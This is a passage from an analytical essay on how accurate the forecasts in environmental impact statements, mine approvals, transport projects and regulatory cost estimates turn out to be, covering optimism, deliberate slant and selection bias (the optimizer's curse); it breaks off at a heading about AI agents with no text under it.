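Earthworks, an American conservation group that campaigns on mining, published the study with support from a private foundation. The researchers chose the 25 mines partly because their water data were easy to get. They acknowledge that mines with known pollution tend to have more data, so they tried to include clean mines too. The 25 resembled the 71 in most respects, but a larger share lay above shallow groundwater (72% against 59%), which raises the risk of pollution.

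Of the 71 mines, 61 had operated at some point, and this choice left 36 of those unexamined. If none of the 36 caused a breach, the true rate was 19 of 61, or 31%, and a prediction of clean water would still have been wrong at nearly one mine in three. If all of them did, the rate was 90%. Septoff extends the result to all operating major mines, giving a rate of roughly 75%, which assumes that the unexamined mines were like the examined ones.

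*Mining report stirs industry buzz* (Ragsdale, 2007) collected reactions to the study. Laura Skaer of the Northwest Mining Association told readers to "consider the source", said that both lead researchers earned much of their living as expert witnesses against mines, and called some of the material outdated. She also objected that the researchers had taken sole responsibility for the study without the balance of a peer review. The researchers had sent versions to federal regulators and industry consultants for comment, but found it difficult to get every example checked.

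The funding is a good reason to check how the researchers chose the mines and rated the forecasts, since both involved judgement. It is a weaker reason to doubt the breaches, because the measurements came largely from state agencies and later impact statements for the same mines. Skaer's remark that the study did not analyse permits or enforcement matters more. A pollutant can exceed a water standard without the company breaking its permit. At McLaughlin, for example, officials recorded no violations in surface water because of how they calculated the natural background level. The study therefore measures whether the water stayed as clean as forecast, and provides little evidence of whether companies broke the law.

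Regulators disagreed with each other. Tom Crafford of Alaska's Department of Natural Resources said the state looks at predictions very critically and changes permits when monitoring finds a problem, although its monitoring does not compare results with the original forecasts. Patty McGrath of the US Environmental Protection Agency called the research an "important study" but said it relied on older statements and that current ones were better.

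McGrath has a point. The documents date from 1978 to 2004, and according to Maest and colleagues, many mines began to combine long-term and short-term tests of the rock only after 1990. Better tests should reduce errors about the rock's chemistry, but they would do less to reduce errors that come from leaking liners or from the need to forecast compliance to get approval.

### Jobs and taxes from coal mines

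Officials weigh forecast harms against forecast benefits, and the benefit forecasts can be wrong too. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) audited three coal mines in endangered caribou habitat in British Columbia. The mines provided 59% of the employment and 34% of the corporate tax revenue forecast in their assessments. Tax revenue probably fell further short because it depends on profit, and a mine can keep most of its workers through an unprofitable year.

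The audit covered 1999 to 2019, according to CTV News' *B.C. coal mines' economic impact overstated, thwarting environmental analysis*. Conuma Resources, which took over all three mines in 2016, did not dispute the numbers but argued that a jump in coal prices in 2021 should have closed much of the gap. It also said that its workforce had grown from 802 in 2020 to 1,073. The head of the province's mining association called the results outdated and pointed out that coal left in the ground when prices are low can still be mined later.

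That is a reasonable objection to the size of the shortfall. The three mines also sold coal from the same district into the same market, so one slump could have hurt all of them, and together they are little more than one independent case. But if an official accepts damage to caribou habitat in return for jobs in a particular decade, and the jobs come ten years later, the official has not received the benefit promised in the statement.

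A larger audit, *Does regulation delay mines?* (2024), covers mines of all kinds, so its results don't depend on a single market. It includes 27 mines that British Columbia approved and that were due to open between 1995 and 2022. Thirteen never operated, most often because of prices or other economic conditions. Production averaged 23% of the forecast across the 24 mines with enough data, and jobs averaged 12% of the forecast across the 17 with enough employment data.

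Mines that never opened lower these averages. The 11 operating mines with enough data produced about half their forecast output, and the four with enough employment data provided about half the forecast jobs. Results varied widely. Mt. Milligan, a copper and gold mine, employed 11% more people than forecast, and two other mines slightly exceeded their forecast production.

The scoring also covers only the forecast period, so a mine that opens late gets a zero for each missed year, and anything it produces after its forecast closing date does not count. Willow Creek, one of the three coal mines, was forecast to run from 1999 to 2013 with 110 workers. It opened in 2005, and by this method it averaged 21 workers. It was still operating in 2024, but its jobs after 2013 did not count.

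Officials in the province have had little opportunity to learn from these errors. Al Bouchi, Collard and Dempsey (2025), in *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector*, report that no government agency systematically checks how much of the forecast benefit materializes. The province's assessment office told CTV News that since December 2019 companies have had to disclose possible overestimates during the assessment. Counting jobs after approval would still require data that mining companies do not have to publish.

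### Did the errors always favour the project?

Forecasts for other kinds of project have also erred against the developer, by overstating the harm from some Finnish roads and the piling time at offshore wind farms. Environmental specialists are therefore probably not optimistic about everything. Mines may differ because a road can usually go ahead even if its statement forecasts some harm, whereas a mine's statement had to forecast clean water.

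In other cases the main problem is scatter rather than bias. In Lintott and colleagues' comparison of wind farm sites, the ranking by assessed risk to bats accounted for only about 13% of the variation in the ranking by deaths (the square of the correlation of 0.36). A correlation does not show whether the assessments were too high or too low on average, but even if they were right on average, an official using them to decide which wind farms needed protective measures for bats would often have chosen the wrong sites.

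## What do impact forecasts leave out?

*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* reports that the UK auditors who checked 865 predictions found only six impacts that the statements had not predicted, about one for every five projects. Critics think omission is a much bigger problem. The British Ecological Society wrote in *Environmental impact assessments around the world do not meet scientific standards* that assessment reports "often did not consider a broad enough range of impacts". Both can be right, because auditors who start from the predictions can miss effects that nobody predicted.

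### Why audits find so few omissions

Suppose the impact statement for a quarry road covers trout, noise and truck traffic. The auditor asks for data on all three, and the company has them because its monitoring follows the same list. If trucks have also brought in a weed that is choking a nearby meadow, nobody has measured it, and the auditor will hear about it only if somebody mentions it.

A better method is to record the outcomes first and then look for each one in the statement. Morrison-Saunders did this for six Western Australian projects and found that 14% of impacts were unexpected, or nearly two per project. That is about eight times the rate in the UK audit, although differences between the projects may explain part of the gap. Even this count is probably too low, because monitoring at the Australian projects was patchy and presumably missed some effects that nobody had thought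 of.

*Effective Impact Prediction*, Molefe's master's dissertation, examined two power stations and a pumped-storage scheme built by Eskom, the South African electricity company. The projects' impact statements had missed 9% of the impacts that occurred, and about half of the omissions concerned water or air quality. Molefe thought that most of the missed impacts were temporary and did little damage. But the projects were still under way, so slow effects had had little time to appear. The evidence was also limited to audit reports, aerial photographs and interviews.

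To count omissions properly, someone would have to choose what to measure without reading the statement, then measure it before and after construction, both at the site and at similar places without a project. The auditors in these studies had to use whatever evidence they could still find.

Auditors can also record an omission as an inaccurate prediction. If a forecaster forgets that a new road attracts extra drivers, the traffic forecast will be too low, and an auditor will count one inaccurate prediction and no unpredicted effects. The number of unpredicted effects is therefore a poor guide to how much the forecasters left out.

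### Effects that add up across projects

Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally*, examined 68 statements from seven jurisdictions, including British Columbia, Brazil, and England and Wales. They assessed how the statements handled cumulative effects, the combined effects of a project and other past, present or future projects. Only 15% explicitly considered that these effects might add up, and another 4% considered that they might interact, making the total larger or smaller than the sum. Another 53% described a method without mentioning how effects combine, and 28% gave no method.

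Officials usually approve projects one at a time, so a forecast for one project can leave out the combined harm of several. Suppose an agency counts a trout loss above 20% as harm, and five roads across the same stream each kill 10% of the trout that remain. Each road passes, but together they kill 41% of the trout. An auditor who checks any one of the roads will find its 10% forecast accurate.

None of the 68 statements proposed additional mitigation for cumulative effects. Singh and colleagues suggest that this may be because developers control only their own sites.

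Even when someone adds up the effects, the result depends on what they include. The Olympic Dam copper and uranium mine in South Australia pumps water from the Great Artesian Basin, an underground reserve that also supplies farms and feeds desert springs. Parliament of Australia's *Appraisals of Environmental Performance at Ranger and the Olympic Dam Operation*, a committee report from the 1990s, says the mine took about 3% of the water drawn from the state's part of the basin. A dissenting report, Parliament of Australia's *Environmental Impacts*, objects that this total includes springs and natural leakage. The mine took 9% of the water that people extracted, and the dissenters expected its share to reach about 25% once a new group of wells was in use.

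### Traffic with and without a new road

Forecasts can also leave out how people respond to a project. A faster road leads some people to travel more often, go further or drive instead of taking the train. Transport researchers call the extra driving induced traffic. Næss, Nicolaisen and Strand (2012) point out in *Traffic Forecasts Ignoring Induced Demand* that traffic models still often omit it, even though the theory of induced traffic is more than 60 years old and widely accepted.

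In *Do Planners Get it Right?*, Welde and Odeck (2011) found that traffic forecasts for Norwegian toll roads were fairly accurate, but that toll-free roads generally carried more traffic than forecast. They suggest that planners may have ignored induced traffic, the extra trips people make because a road has improved. The difference fits that explanation, since a toll discourages some of these trips. But planners may also have taken more care over toll roads, where expected revenue depends on the traffic forecast.

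The effect of a road is the difference between what happens with it and what would happen without it, so forecasters need to get both right. Auditors usually can't check the forecast of what would happen without the road, because the road exists by the time they audit it. Nicolaisen and Næss (2013), in *The (in)accuracy of travel demand forecasts*, found 35 planned roads in Denmark and the UK where this check was possible. In each case, the authorities had abandoned or delayed the road, or construction had not noticeably disturbed traffic, so counts from the year before opening still reflected the old network.

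Actual traffic was on average 7% below the forecast (95% confidence interval 3% to 11%). Nicolaisen and Næss could not establish the cause, but most of the forecasts assumed that traffic would grow at a fixed annual rate. When a road becomes congested, some drivers look for alternatives, which slows the growth.

A 7% error can matter a great deal on a road that is nearly full. Nicolaisen and Næss give the example of a lane that can carry 2,000 vehicles an hour, where speed falls by 21% at 1,900 vehicles and by 43% at 1,995. On a ten-kilometre stretch where traffic normally moves at 100 km/h, each driver would be delayed by 1.6 minutes at 1,900 vehicles and 4.5 minutes at 1,995. If planners forecast 1,995 vehicles and only 1,900 come, a new road that removes the whole delay will save each driver little more than a third of the forecast time. On a half-empty road, a 5% error like this would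 make almost no difference.

The sample may exaggerate the bias, since authorities may have postponed some of the roads because traffic was growing slowly. But if the result holds more widely, it adds to the error from induced traffic. Planners expect too much congestion without the road and too little with it, and both mistakes make the road look more useful than it is. In the journal version, *Roads to nowhere* (2015), Nicolaisen and Næss conclude that appraisals overstate the benefits of building roads to relieve congestion.

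### Effects outside the study area or period

Every statement covers a limited area and period and does not forecast effects beyond them. Singh and colleagues looked at statements for nine mines at risk of acid drainage. Most covered no more than four years after the mine closed. Only one covered a period long enough to match the published evidence, which shows that acid drainage can last for decades or centuries.

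All nine statements proposed ways to prevent or treat the acid, and these may work. But a forecast that covered only the first four years can pass an audit even if a treatment system fails 20 years after closure.

It is harder to tell how often the study area was too small. In every jurisdiction, Singh and colleagues found several statements whose boundaries did not follow the range of the animals assessed, but they could not count how often this happened because many statements named a species but not the population.

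### A mistaken model of the site

Hydrologists usually forecast a mine's effect on groundwater with a computer model. They base it on a conceptual model, which is their judgment of which rock layers carry water, where faults block the flow, and where water enters and leaves the site. Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, defines a surprise as new data that invalidate the conceptual model, and estimates from limited evidence that surprises occur in 20–30% of model analyses. The true rate could be higher, because people discover surprises only if they collect more data, or lower, if researchers mostly revisit models that have already had problems.

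Before using a model, hydrologists calibrate it by adjusting its numbers until it reproduces past measurements. In *From Models to Performance Assessment* (2003), Bredehoeft warned that they can often calibrate a model even when the conceptual model behind it is wrong.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that pumping 10 million cubic metres of water a year has lowered the water table by one metre a year. One hydrologist assumes that no water flows into the aquifer and that it releases 10 million cubic metres for each metre the water table falls. Another assumes that 5 million cubic metres flow in each year from neighbouring rock and that the aquifer releases only 5 million per metre. Both models match the record exactly. But if a mine doubles the pumping to 20 million cubic metres a year, the first model forecasts a decline of two metres a year and the second forecasts three.

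Running both models before approval would show the reviewer that the two disagree. But *A review of conceptual model uncertainty in groundwater research* reports that groundwater researchers rarely use models to test even one hypothesis about a site, let alone several.

At Olympic Dam, the 1982 impact statement correctly forecast that two springs would stop flowing. The state government told the parliamentary committee that most declines in spring flow had been smaller than forecast. But flow at some springs, notably Bopeechee, fell more than expected, partly because of geological structures that nobody had identified when the modelling began. Monitoring revealed the problem, and the operator began returning water to the ground to restore pressure.

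Managers can often correct such errors if they notice them in time. At the six Western Australian projects, managers responded to 28 of the 31 impacts that needed a response. The statements had predicted 18 of those 28 inaccurately or not at all.

### When minor successes hide a major failure

*A retrospective view of the quality of the fauna component*, a study by the company that operates the Olympic Dam mine, compares what the mine's impact statement said about wildlife with ten years of later monitoring and research. The statement had confirmed or predicted more than 95% of the amphibian, reptile and bird species later recorded there. It was less accurate for mammals, because several desert species are usually scarce but occasionally multiply rapidly. The pilot field survey was of little value, but the literature review was essential to the statement.

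This is a good result, but it concerns which animals lived at the site and does not test whether the forecasters knew how the mine would affect them. A statement can also score highly by listing every species known in the region, since the 95% figure is not lowered by predicted species that never appeared.

The forecast for the mine's waste was much less accurate. In a 1983 supplement to the statement, which BHP has put online, the developers wrote that their method of storing tailings would "effectively eliminate seepage". Neutralising the acidic tailings would have made heavy metals settle out of the liquid, a useful precaution in case the storage leaked. The developers decided it was not worth the extra cost, water and land because they expected no significant leak.

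In February 1994 the operator revealed that 1 to 5 million cubic metres of waste water had leaked out and raised the local water table by ten metres, according to Thirlwall's article *Uranium scare in SA* in the activist newspaper Green Left. A state parliamentary inquiry later attributed the leak to unlined ponds and liquid standing on the tailings, and said poor supervision had contributed. It found no harm to people or the environment on the evidence then available, but cautioned that nobody knew what had happened to the liquid underground.

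The developers had considered seepage, so this was a wrong prediction, not an omission. But it would barely affect the result of an audit that gave it the same weight as each correctly listed bird or lizard. The same happens when a statement omits a major effect. Suppose a statement correctly forecasts 19 effects that each cost $10,000 to repair, and omits a twentieth that costs $5 million. It has predicted 95% of the effects but less than 4% of the total repair cost.

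Forecasters can reduce the risk of omission by listing more effects, and Molefe suspects that some consultants do this deliberately. But this makes the documents longer. *What would environmental impact assessment look like if we started from scratch* (Bond, Retief and colleagues, 2024) cites an average of 700 pages for American statements and almost 10,000 for British offshore wind farms in 2013, too much for people to read in full. An official who stops reading before reaching a serious effect is no better informed about it than if the statement had left it out.

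## Why do approved forecasts turn out too favourable?

Omitting a harm, underestimating a leak or overstating the number of jobs makes a project look better than it is. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for these errors. Forecasters may be honest but optimistic, or they may deliberately slant their figures to win approval. The third possibility is that forecasts are right on average across all candidate projects, but officials tend to approve the projects whose forecasts err in their favour, which statisticians call selection bias.

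Optimism, deliberate slanting and selection bias may all affect the same project, but they call for different remedies. A reviewer can offset general optimism with a standard deduction. Forecasters who deliberately slant their figures can respond to the deduction by slanting them more, so their incentives have to change. Selection bias would remain even if every forecaster were honest and realistic.

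The explanations also lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Rejected projects, if someone built them anyway | Forecasts on which no approval depends | What forecasters privately expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest optimism | Worse than forecast | Too favourable | The published figure |
| Deliberate slant | Worse than forecast | Right on average | Something worse than the published figure |
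| Selection | Better than forecast, on average | Right on average | The published figure |

The best evidence would come from rejected projects, but few are built, so researchers rely on experiments, interviews and comparisons between different kinds of project.

### Rail lines, bridges and roads

Transport provides the most data, because anyone can compare a budget with the final bill and count the passengers. Flyvbjerg's inaugural lecture, *Truth and Lies About Megaprojects* (2007), summarised his team's results. The inflation-adjusted cost data cover 258 projects in 20 countries, and the traffic data come from 14 countries.

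| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Standard deviation | Average traffic compared with forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% (58 projects) | 38.4 points | 51.4% lower (25 projects) | 28.1 points |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% (33 projects) | 62.4 points | – | – |
| Roads | 20.4% (167 projects) | 29.9 points | 9.5% higher (183 projects) | 44.3 points |

Nine out of ten projects cost more than forecast, and the overruns did not shrink over the 70 years of data. Nine out of ten rail forecasts also overestimated passenger numbers. Data on both costs and passengers were available for 12 urban rail projects. On average, these cost 40.3% more and carried 47.8% fewer passengers than forecast. A line with exactly those errors costs about 2.7 times as much per passenger as the forecast implied.

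Road traffic forecasts were also inaccurate, and half missed by more than 20%, but about as many were too low as too high. Their errors were mostly scatter, while the rail forecasts also had a strong bias.

Flyvbjerg argued that errors from technical causes, such as poor data and simple mistakes, would average about zero. Four of the five sets of errors he tested had an average clearly different from zero, so he ruled out technical causes, which left optimism and deliberate slant as explanations.

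### What the forecasters believed

Optimism has good experimental support as an explanation. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take and what it will cost, even when one knows that most similar tasks ran over. In one experiment, psychology students predicted when they would finish their honours theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than predicted, and 70% finished later than they had predicted. No funding depended on their answers, so they had little reason to deceive anybody.

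The first figure in a plan can also keep later estimates low. In another experiment, estate agents visited a house and estimated its value after receiving a booklet with a listing price. The experimenters varied this price by up to 11%, and the agents' valuations were affected by it, although the agents denied this. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that a construction plan has the same effect. Managers start from the plan and add a reserve for surprises, but they add too little.

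They also cite a study of 44 chemical plants built by private companies, where construction cost more than twice the first estimates. The companies were spending their own money, which suggests that overruns can occur without deception by a public body. But managers in a company also compete for funds, so they may have had their own reasons to give low estimates.

Most of the evidence that forecasts are deliberately slanted comes from people who worked on them. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi interviewed officials, planners and consultants involved in large British transport projects. One planner, whom Flyvbjerg considers typical, said "You know that the budget is too low". The planner found it difficult to tell this to politicians, who knew that high costs would reduce the chance of national funding. Another planner described approval as "passing the test".

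Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the interests of the people involved. A local government that wants a tunnel competes with others for state money. It knows more about its tunnel than the state does, and the next election will probably come before the final bill. Flyvbjerg and colleagues give the Sydney Opera House as an example. Construction began in 1959 with a budget of 7 million Australian dollars, which they describe as a low political figure meant to get the project approved before an election. The building opened in 1973, ten years late, at a cost of 102 million.

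These accounts are strong evidence that some planners and politicians knew their figures were too low, but they don't show how much of the average overrun came from deception. A planner looking back on an overrun may also find it easier to say that everyone knew the real cost than to admit a mistake.

A project's forecast can start as an honest error and become a deception. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) describes the French attempt to dig a canal through Panama in the 1880s. The engineers had worked on the Suez Canal and honestly underestimated the task in Panama, which was much harder. When the scale of the task became clear, the company's leaders refused to revise the cost estimate because they feared the share price would collapse.

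### A database of 1,291 road projects

Results from a larger collection of road forecasts differ from the rail results. *Large-N Analysis*, a chapter of an American research report on traffic forecasting, describes a database of 1,291 projects from six US states and four European countries. The researchers collected whatever records the agencies had kept, so the sample is not random. Almost half the projects were for repaving, and about 90% opened in 2003 or later.

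Traffic was 5.6% below the forecast on average, but this bias was much smaller than the scatter. The average error, ignoring direction, was 17.3%, and 90% of the projects had traffic between 38% below and 37% above the forecast.

The recession that began in 2008 explains most of the bias. People without jobs drive less, and the researchers estimated from earlier work that traffic falls by 3% for each percentage point rise in unemployment. After this adjustment, traffic averaged 1.3% above the forecast. People planning roads in 2005 had nothing to gain from failing to foresee the recession.

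The direction of the error also changed over time. On average, projects that opened before 2003 had more traffic than forecast, and later ones had less. Driving per person in the United States grew quickly in the 1980s and 1990s and then levelled off, and the forecasters seem to have missed both trends. Part of the shift remained after the adjustment for the recession.

The researchers found that newer forecasts were more accurate, whereas Flyvbjerg found no improvement over 30 years. Better methods may have helped, but the mix of projects also changed, from mostly major construction in the older records to a large number of routine jobs on existing roads in the newer ones.

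The difference between rail and road may be partly due to how governments pay for them. US states receive much of their road money by formula, so a traffic forecast may have little influence on whether a road is built. Promoters then gain less by inflating the forecast, and officials are less likely to select roads whose traffic has been overestimated. Toll roads need investors who rely on the forecast, and in a worldwide sample, traffic on toll roads averaged 23% below forecast. Deliberate slant and selection could both explain this pattern. General optimism explains it less well, because it should affect free roads too.

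However, a low traffic forecast can also make a toll-free road look better, because a forecast that leaves out induced traffic understates future congestion. In the database, projects that added capacity had, on average, slightly more traffic than forecast. The small average error for roads is therefore weak evidence that their forecasts were not slanted.

### How honest forecasts produce disappointing projects

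Flyvbjerg argued against honest error as the explanation because he expected honest errors to average zero among completed projects. That holds only if approval does not depend on the forecast. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed what happens when it does.

In their model, each candidate project has a true payoff that nobody knows in advance. The forecast differs from this payoff by a random error, and the errors average zero across all candidates. The further a project's forecast lies above a threshold, the more likely officials are to approve it, although other considerations can also influence them.

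Suppose two roads are equally good, but one is forecast to be better than it is and the other worse. Officials approve the first and reject the second. They later discover the overestimate but never the underestimate, because nobody builds the second road. Approved projects therefore disappoint on average, even when the forecasts for all candidates are unbiased.

A stricter threshold makes the disappointment larger. If the threshold is so low that every project passes, the average error is zero. As officials raise it, among projects with the same true payoff, those with the least favourable errors drop out first, so the average error of the remaining projects must rise.

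Selecting projects by forecast is still worthwhile if better projects tend to get better forecasts. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that approved projects are then better on average than projects chosen at random, and that a stricter threshold increases this advantage. If an official responds to disappointing results by raising the threshold, the approved projects will be better on average but will also fall further short of their forecasts.

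To see how large the effect could be, they used 461 road and rail investments that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. They treated the official estimates of costs and benefits as the true values, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the selected projects' costs and benefits were each about 15% worse than forecast. When it was 50%, they were each about 30% worse.

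More competition increased the bias. When errors were 40% and only one project in ten was selected, forecasts for the selected projects understated costs by almost 40% and overstated benefits by almost 30%. These projects still had a much better average benefit-cost ratio than a random selection would have had.

For comparison, a review of 21 studies found average cost overruns of between 0% and 50%. Selection alone could therefore produce overruns as large as most of those reported. It explains errors in rail passenger forecasts less well. The average rail forecast was 106% too high, compared with roughly 30% for benefits in the simulations. Selection alone could explain the rail figures only if random errors were much larger, or competition much tougher, than the simulations assumed.

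The simulation shows how selection could bias forecasts, but it doesn't measure the actual effect in Sweden. The official estimates contain errors of their own, which probably make the projects look more different from each other than they are. Eliasson and Fosgerau found that selection bias is larger when the true payoffs are more alike, so for a given level of error the real effect could be larger than the simulated one.

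Selection bias also requires that forecasts influence decisions, but some studies have found that the benefit-cost ratio has little or no effect on which projects governments choose. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that expected costs almost always matter because money is scarce. Planners also discard many ideas on the basis of rough figures long before anyone publishes a forecast.

They say there is substantial evidence that deception occurs, and object only to inferring dishonesty from average overruns. They say they can refute Flyvbjerg's argument but "cannot refute his conclusion".

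### Choosing the best of ten plans

A simple model lets us calculate the disappointment exactly. An agency has *n* candidate plans and can approve only one. The plans' true values follow a standard normal distribution, so they average 0 and about two-thirds lie between −1 and 1. Each forecast equals the plan's true value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The agency approves the plan with the highest forecast.

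| Number of candidates | Average forecast of the chosen plan | Average true value of the chosen plan | Share of chosen plans that fall short of their forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 67% |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 91% |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 99% |

The variances of the true value and the error add up to 2, so the forecasts have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest of the ten forecasts averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18.

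The forecast is the sum of the true value and the error, which have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of any given forecast. The chosen plan's true value therefore averages 1.09, and the other 1.09 is error.

The last column equals *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of candidates. With ten candidates, ten out of eleven chosen plans fall short of their forecasts. This is close to the nine out of ten projects that went over budget in Flyvbjerg's data, although every forecaster in the model is honest and unbiased. The match depends on assuming that errors vary as much as true values, but the model shows that a high share of overruns is not in itself evidence of lying.

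The forecasts are still useful. On average, a plan chosen at random is worth 0, and the plan with the highest of ten forecasts is worth 1.09. Perfect forecasts would raise that average to 1.54.

In the same model, if the agency approves every plan with a forecast above 0, the approved plans have an average forecast of 1.13 and an average true value of 0.56. If it raises the threshold to 2, the averages become 2.64 and 1.32. The higher threshold more than doubles both the average true value of the approved plans and the average amount by which they fall short of their forecasts.

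Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name Smith and Winkler gave it in 2006. In one of their examples, someone chooses among three equally good options using unbiased estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for the chosen option is too high by 0.85 on average.

The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first calculated. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports an error in their original simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they had printed, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

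### Correcting the forecast

In the model with ten plans, the agency can remove the expected disappointment by halving every forecast. The general formula is:

expected true value = *m* + *k* × (forecast − *m*)

Here *m* is the average value of all candidate plans, and *k* is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. In the example, *m* is 0 and *k* is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, *k* would be 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the agency would reduce each forecast by a fifth. The formula doesn't include the number of candidates, so the same correction works for two plans or a hundred.

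Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian correction of this kind. A statistician and a co-author published a similar method a year later, but it attracted almost no attention, according to the statistician's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). Both papers use a hierarchical model to determine, from the whole group of options, how far to pull each estimate towards the group's average.

To estimate *k*, an agency needs records of both forecasts and outcomes. If approval depended only on the forecast, the agency can use approved projects alone, plotting their outcomes against their forecasts and measuring the slope, which is 0.5 in the example. But if officials also relied on private knowledge about the projects, that slope could be misleading.

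Halving fails when some proponents slant their forecasts more than others. Suppose a careful company submits an honest forecast of 3. A second company's honest forecast would be 2, but it adds 2 and submits 4. After halving, the first plan looks worth 1.5 and the second 2, so the agency chooses the second. The agency should have subtracted the slant before halving, which would have given the second plan its correct expected value of 1.

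Halving every forecast never changes their order, so it cannot correct a wrong choice. Unequal slant does more damage than a larger slant that everyone shares. If both companies had added 2, the order would have been right, and the agency could have subtracted 2 from each.

The damage is easy to calculate for ten plans. Let the slants also follow a normal distribution, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, unrelated to the plans' true values. A few modest proponents even undersell their plans. The chosen plan's forecast then averages 3.67, which consists of:

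- 0.89 of true value
- 0.89 of luck
- 1.89 of slant

The agency has picked a proponent who slants nearly twice as much as the average. Halving the forecast gives 1.83, about double the true value. If the agency knew the average and spread of the slants, it could subtract 1 from the forecast and divide by 3 to get the correct expected value, 0.89. But its chosen plan would still be worse on average than one chosen from unslanted forecasts, where the average was 1.09. To close that gap, the agency would have to know how much each proponent slants.

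Eliasson and Fosgerau make the same point about "uplifts", standard percentages that some governments add to cost forecasts. Adding the same uplift to every project makes the total budget more realistic but doesn't change how the projects rank. Uplifts improve the choice of projects only if officials can sort the projects into classes and already know how the bias differs between classes. Reference class forecasting, the remedy Flyvbjerg proposes, derives uplifts from the outcomes of similar past projects.

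Flyvbjerg goes further and argues that competition for approval leads to the "survival of the unfittest", because the projects that look best on paper are those with the most exaggerated forecasts. In the model, the chosen plan does tend to have an exaggerated forecast, but the plan itself, at 0.89, is still better than the average candidate. The worst projects would win regularly only if their proponents exaggerated enough more than others to outweigh the difference in quality. That could happen, since strong projects need to exaggerate less, but the average overruns cannot show whether it does.

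### Regulations that cost less than forecast

Government regulations are a useful test of these explanations because forecasts of their costs are often too high. Before an American agency issues a major rule on pollution or workplace safety, it forecasts what compliance will cost. Since the agency is proposing the rule, we would expect optimism, deliberate slant and selection all to make its forecasts too low.

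Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared forecasts with later estimates for 28 rules in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, the published version of their earlier paper. They counted a forecast as accurate if it was within about 25% of the later figure. By that standard, the forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

Later reviews found a similar but less consistent pattern. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) describes a 2005 review by the White House budget office that covered 40 rules, including some of the same ones. It found 16 forecasts too high, 12 too low and 12 roughly accurate. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) reports six overestimates and two underestimates among eight federal rules. In one of the underestimates, the price of credits under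 a renewable fuels rule exceeded the forecast cost by as much as 1,400% in 2013.

Simpson doubts that these reviews prove a bias. A few rules that cost far more than forecast can offset many that cost less, so most forecasts can be too high even when the average is right. Averaging the ratios of forecast to actual cost can also mislead. If a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, the unbiased forecast is 100. That forecast will be either twice the actual cost or two-thirds of it, and these ratios average 1.33, which looks like a 33% overestimate.

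This objection does not apply to the transport results. Flyvbjerg divided the actual cost by the forecast, and in Simpson's example that calculation gives an average of exactly 1.

Simpson then fitted a straight line to the forecasts and later estimates for 18 rules. The slope was 0.95 with a standard error of 0.08, which is compatible with the slope of 1 that unbiased forecasts should give. But the sample was small and included only one rule from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Individual forecasts were often far off, ranging from about a fifth to 11 times the later estimate.

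Some rules also cost less than forecast because they achieved less than forecast. Harrington and colleagues describe a 1976 safety standard for coke ovens, where industry spent far less than forecast mainly because many plants did not fully comply. When they looked at unit costs instead of total costs, such as the cost per tonne of pollution removed, they found that forecasts by the EPA and the workplace safety agency were too low about as often as too high.

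The most cautious reading is therefore that American regulators did not systematically underestimate costs. Even that counts against the idea that selection always dominates, because if an agency issues the rules that look cheapest, those rules should cost more than forecast. Cost may have had little influence on which rules the agencies issued, since some laws allow them to consider it only indirectly. If it did have much influence, something must have pushed the forecasts up.

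New technology was one such influence. In 1986, when the EPA forecast the cost of phasing out ozone-damaging chemicals, no factory could produce a certain substitute coolant commercially. From 1991, most new American cars with air conditioning used it. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and found that for nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in substantially different ways than the agency had expected. Companies that are free to choose usually depart from the expected method only if they find a cheaper one.

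But new technology should also make railways and bridges cheaper, as Harrington and colleagues point out, yet those projects rarely come in under budget. Regulation is more distinctive in who checks the forecast. The companies that will have to pay for a rule read the draft, know their own costs, and complain if the agency's cost estimate is too low. Nobody has an equally strong reason to complain if it is too high, so this review corrects underestimates and leaves overestimates in place.

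Some agencies deliberately estimate the maximum cost of a rule, because an underestimate could embarrass them or weaken the rule in court. This biases the forecast against the agency's own proposal. It suggests that forecasters avoid whichever error would get them into trouble. They may have done the same at American mines that could get approval only with a forecast of clean water.

Programmes that combine regulation with public spending, such as the American Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, offer a rough check on this idea. According to Harrington and colleagues, the government is more likely to underestimate the cost of such programmes than of ordinary rules. The agency and its contractors both want the work to go ahead, and neither gains by drawing attention to rising costs. Rail projects have the same weakness. The local government that wants the line usually has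 the best data, and the taxpayers who would pay for an overrun have little information to challenge the forecast with.

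## How well do AI agents predict the results of their own plans?

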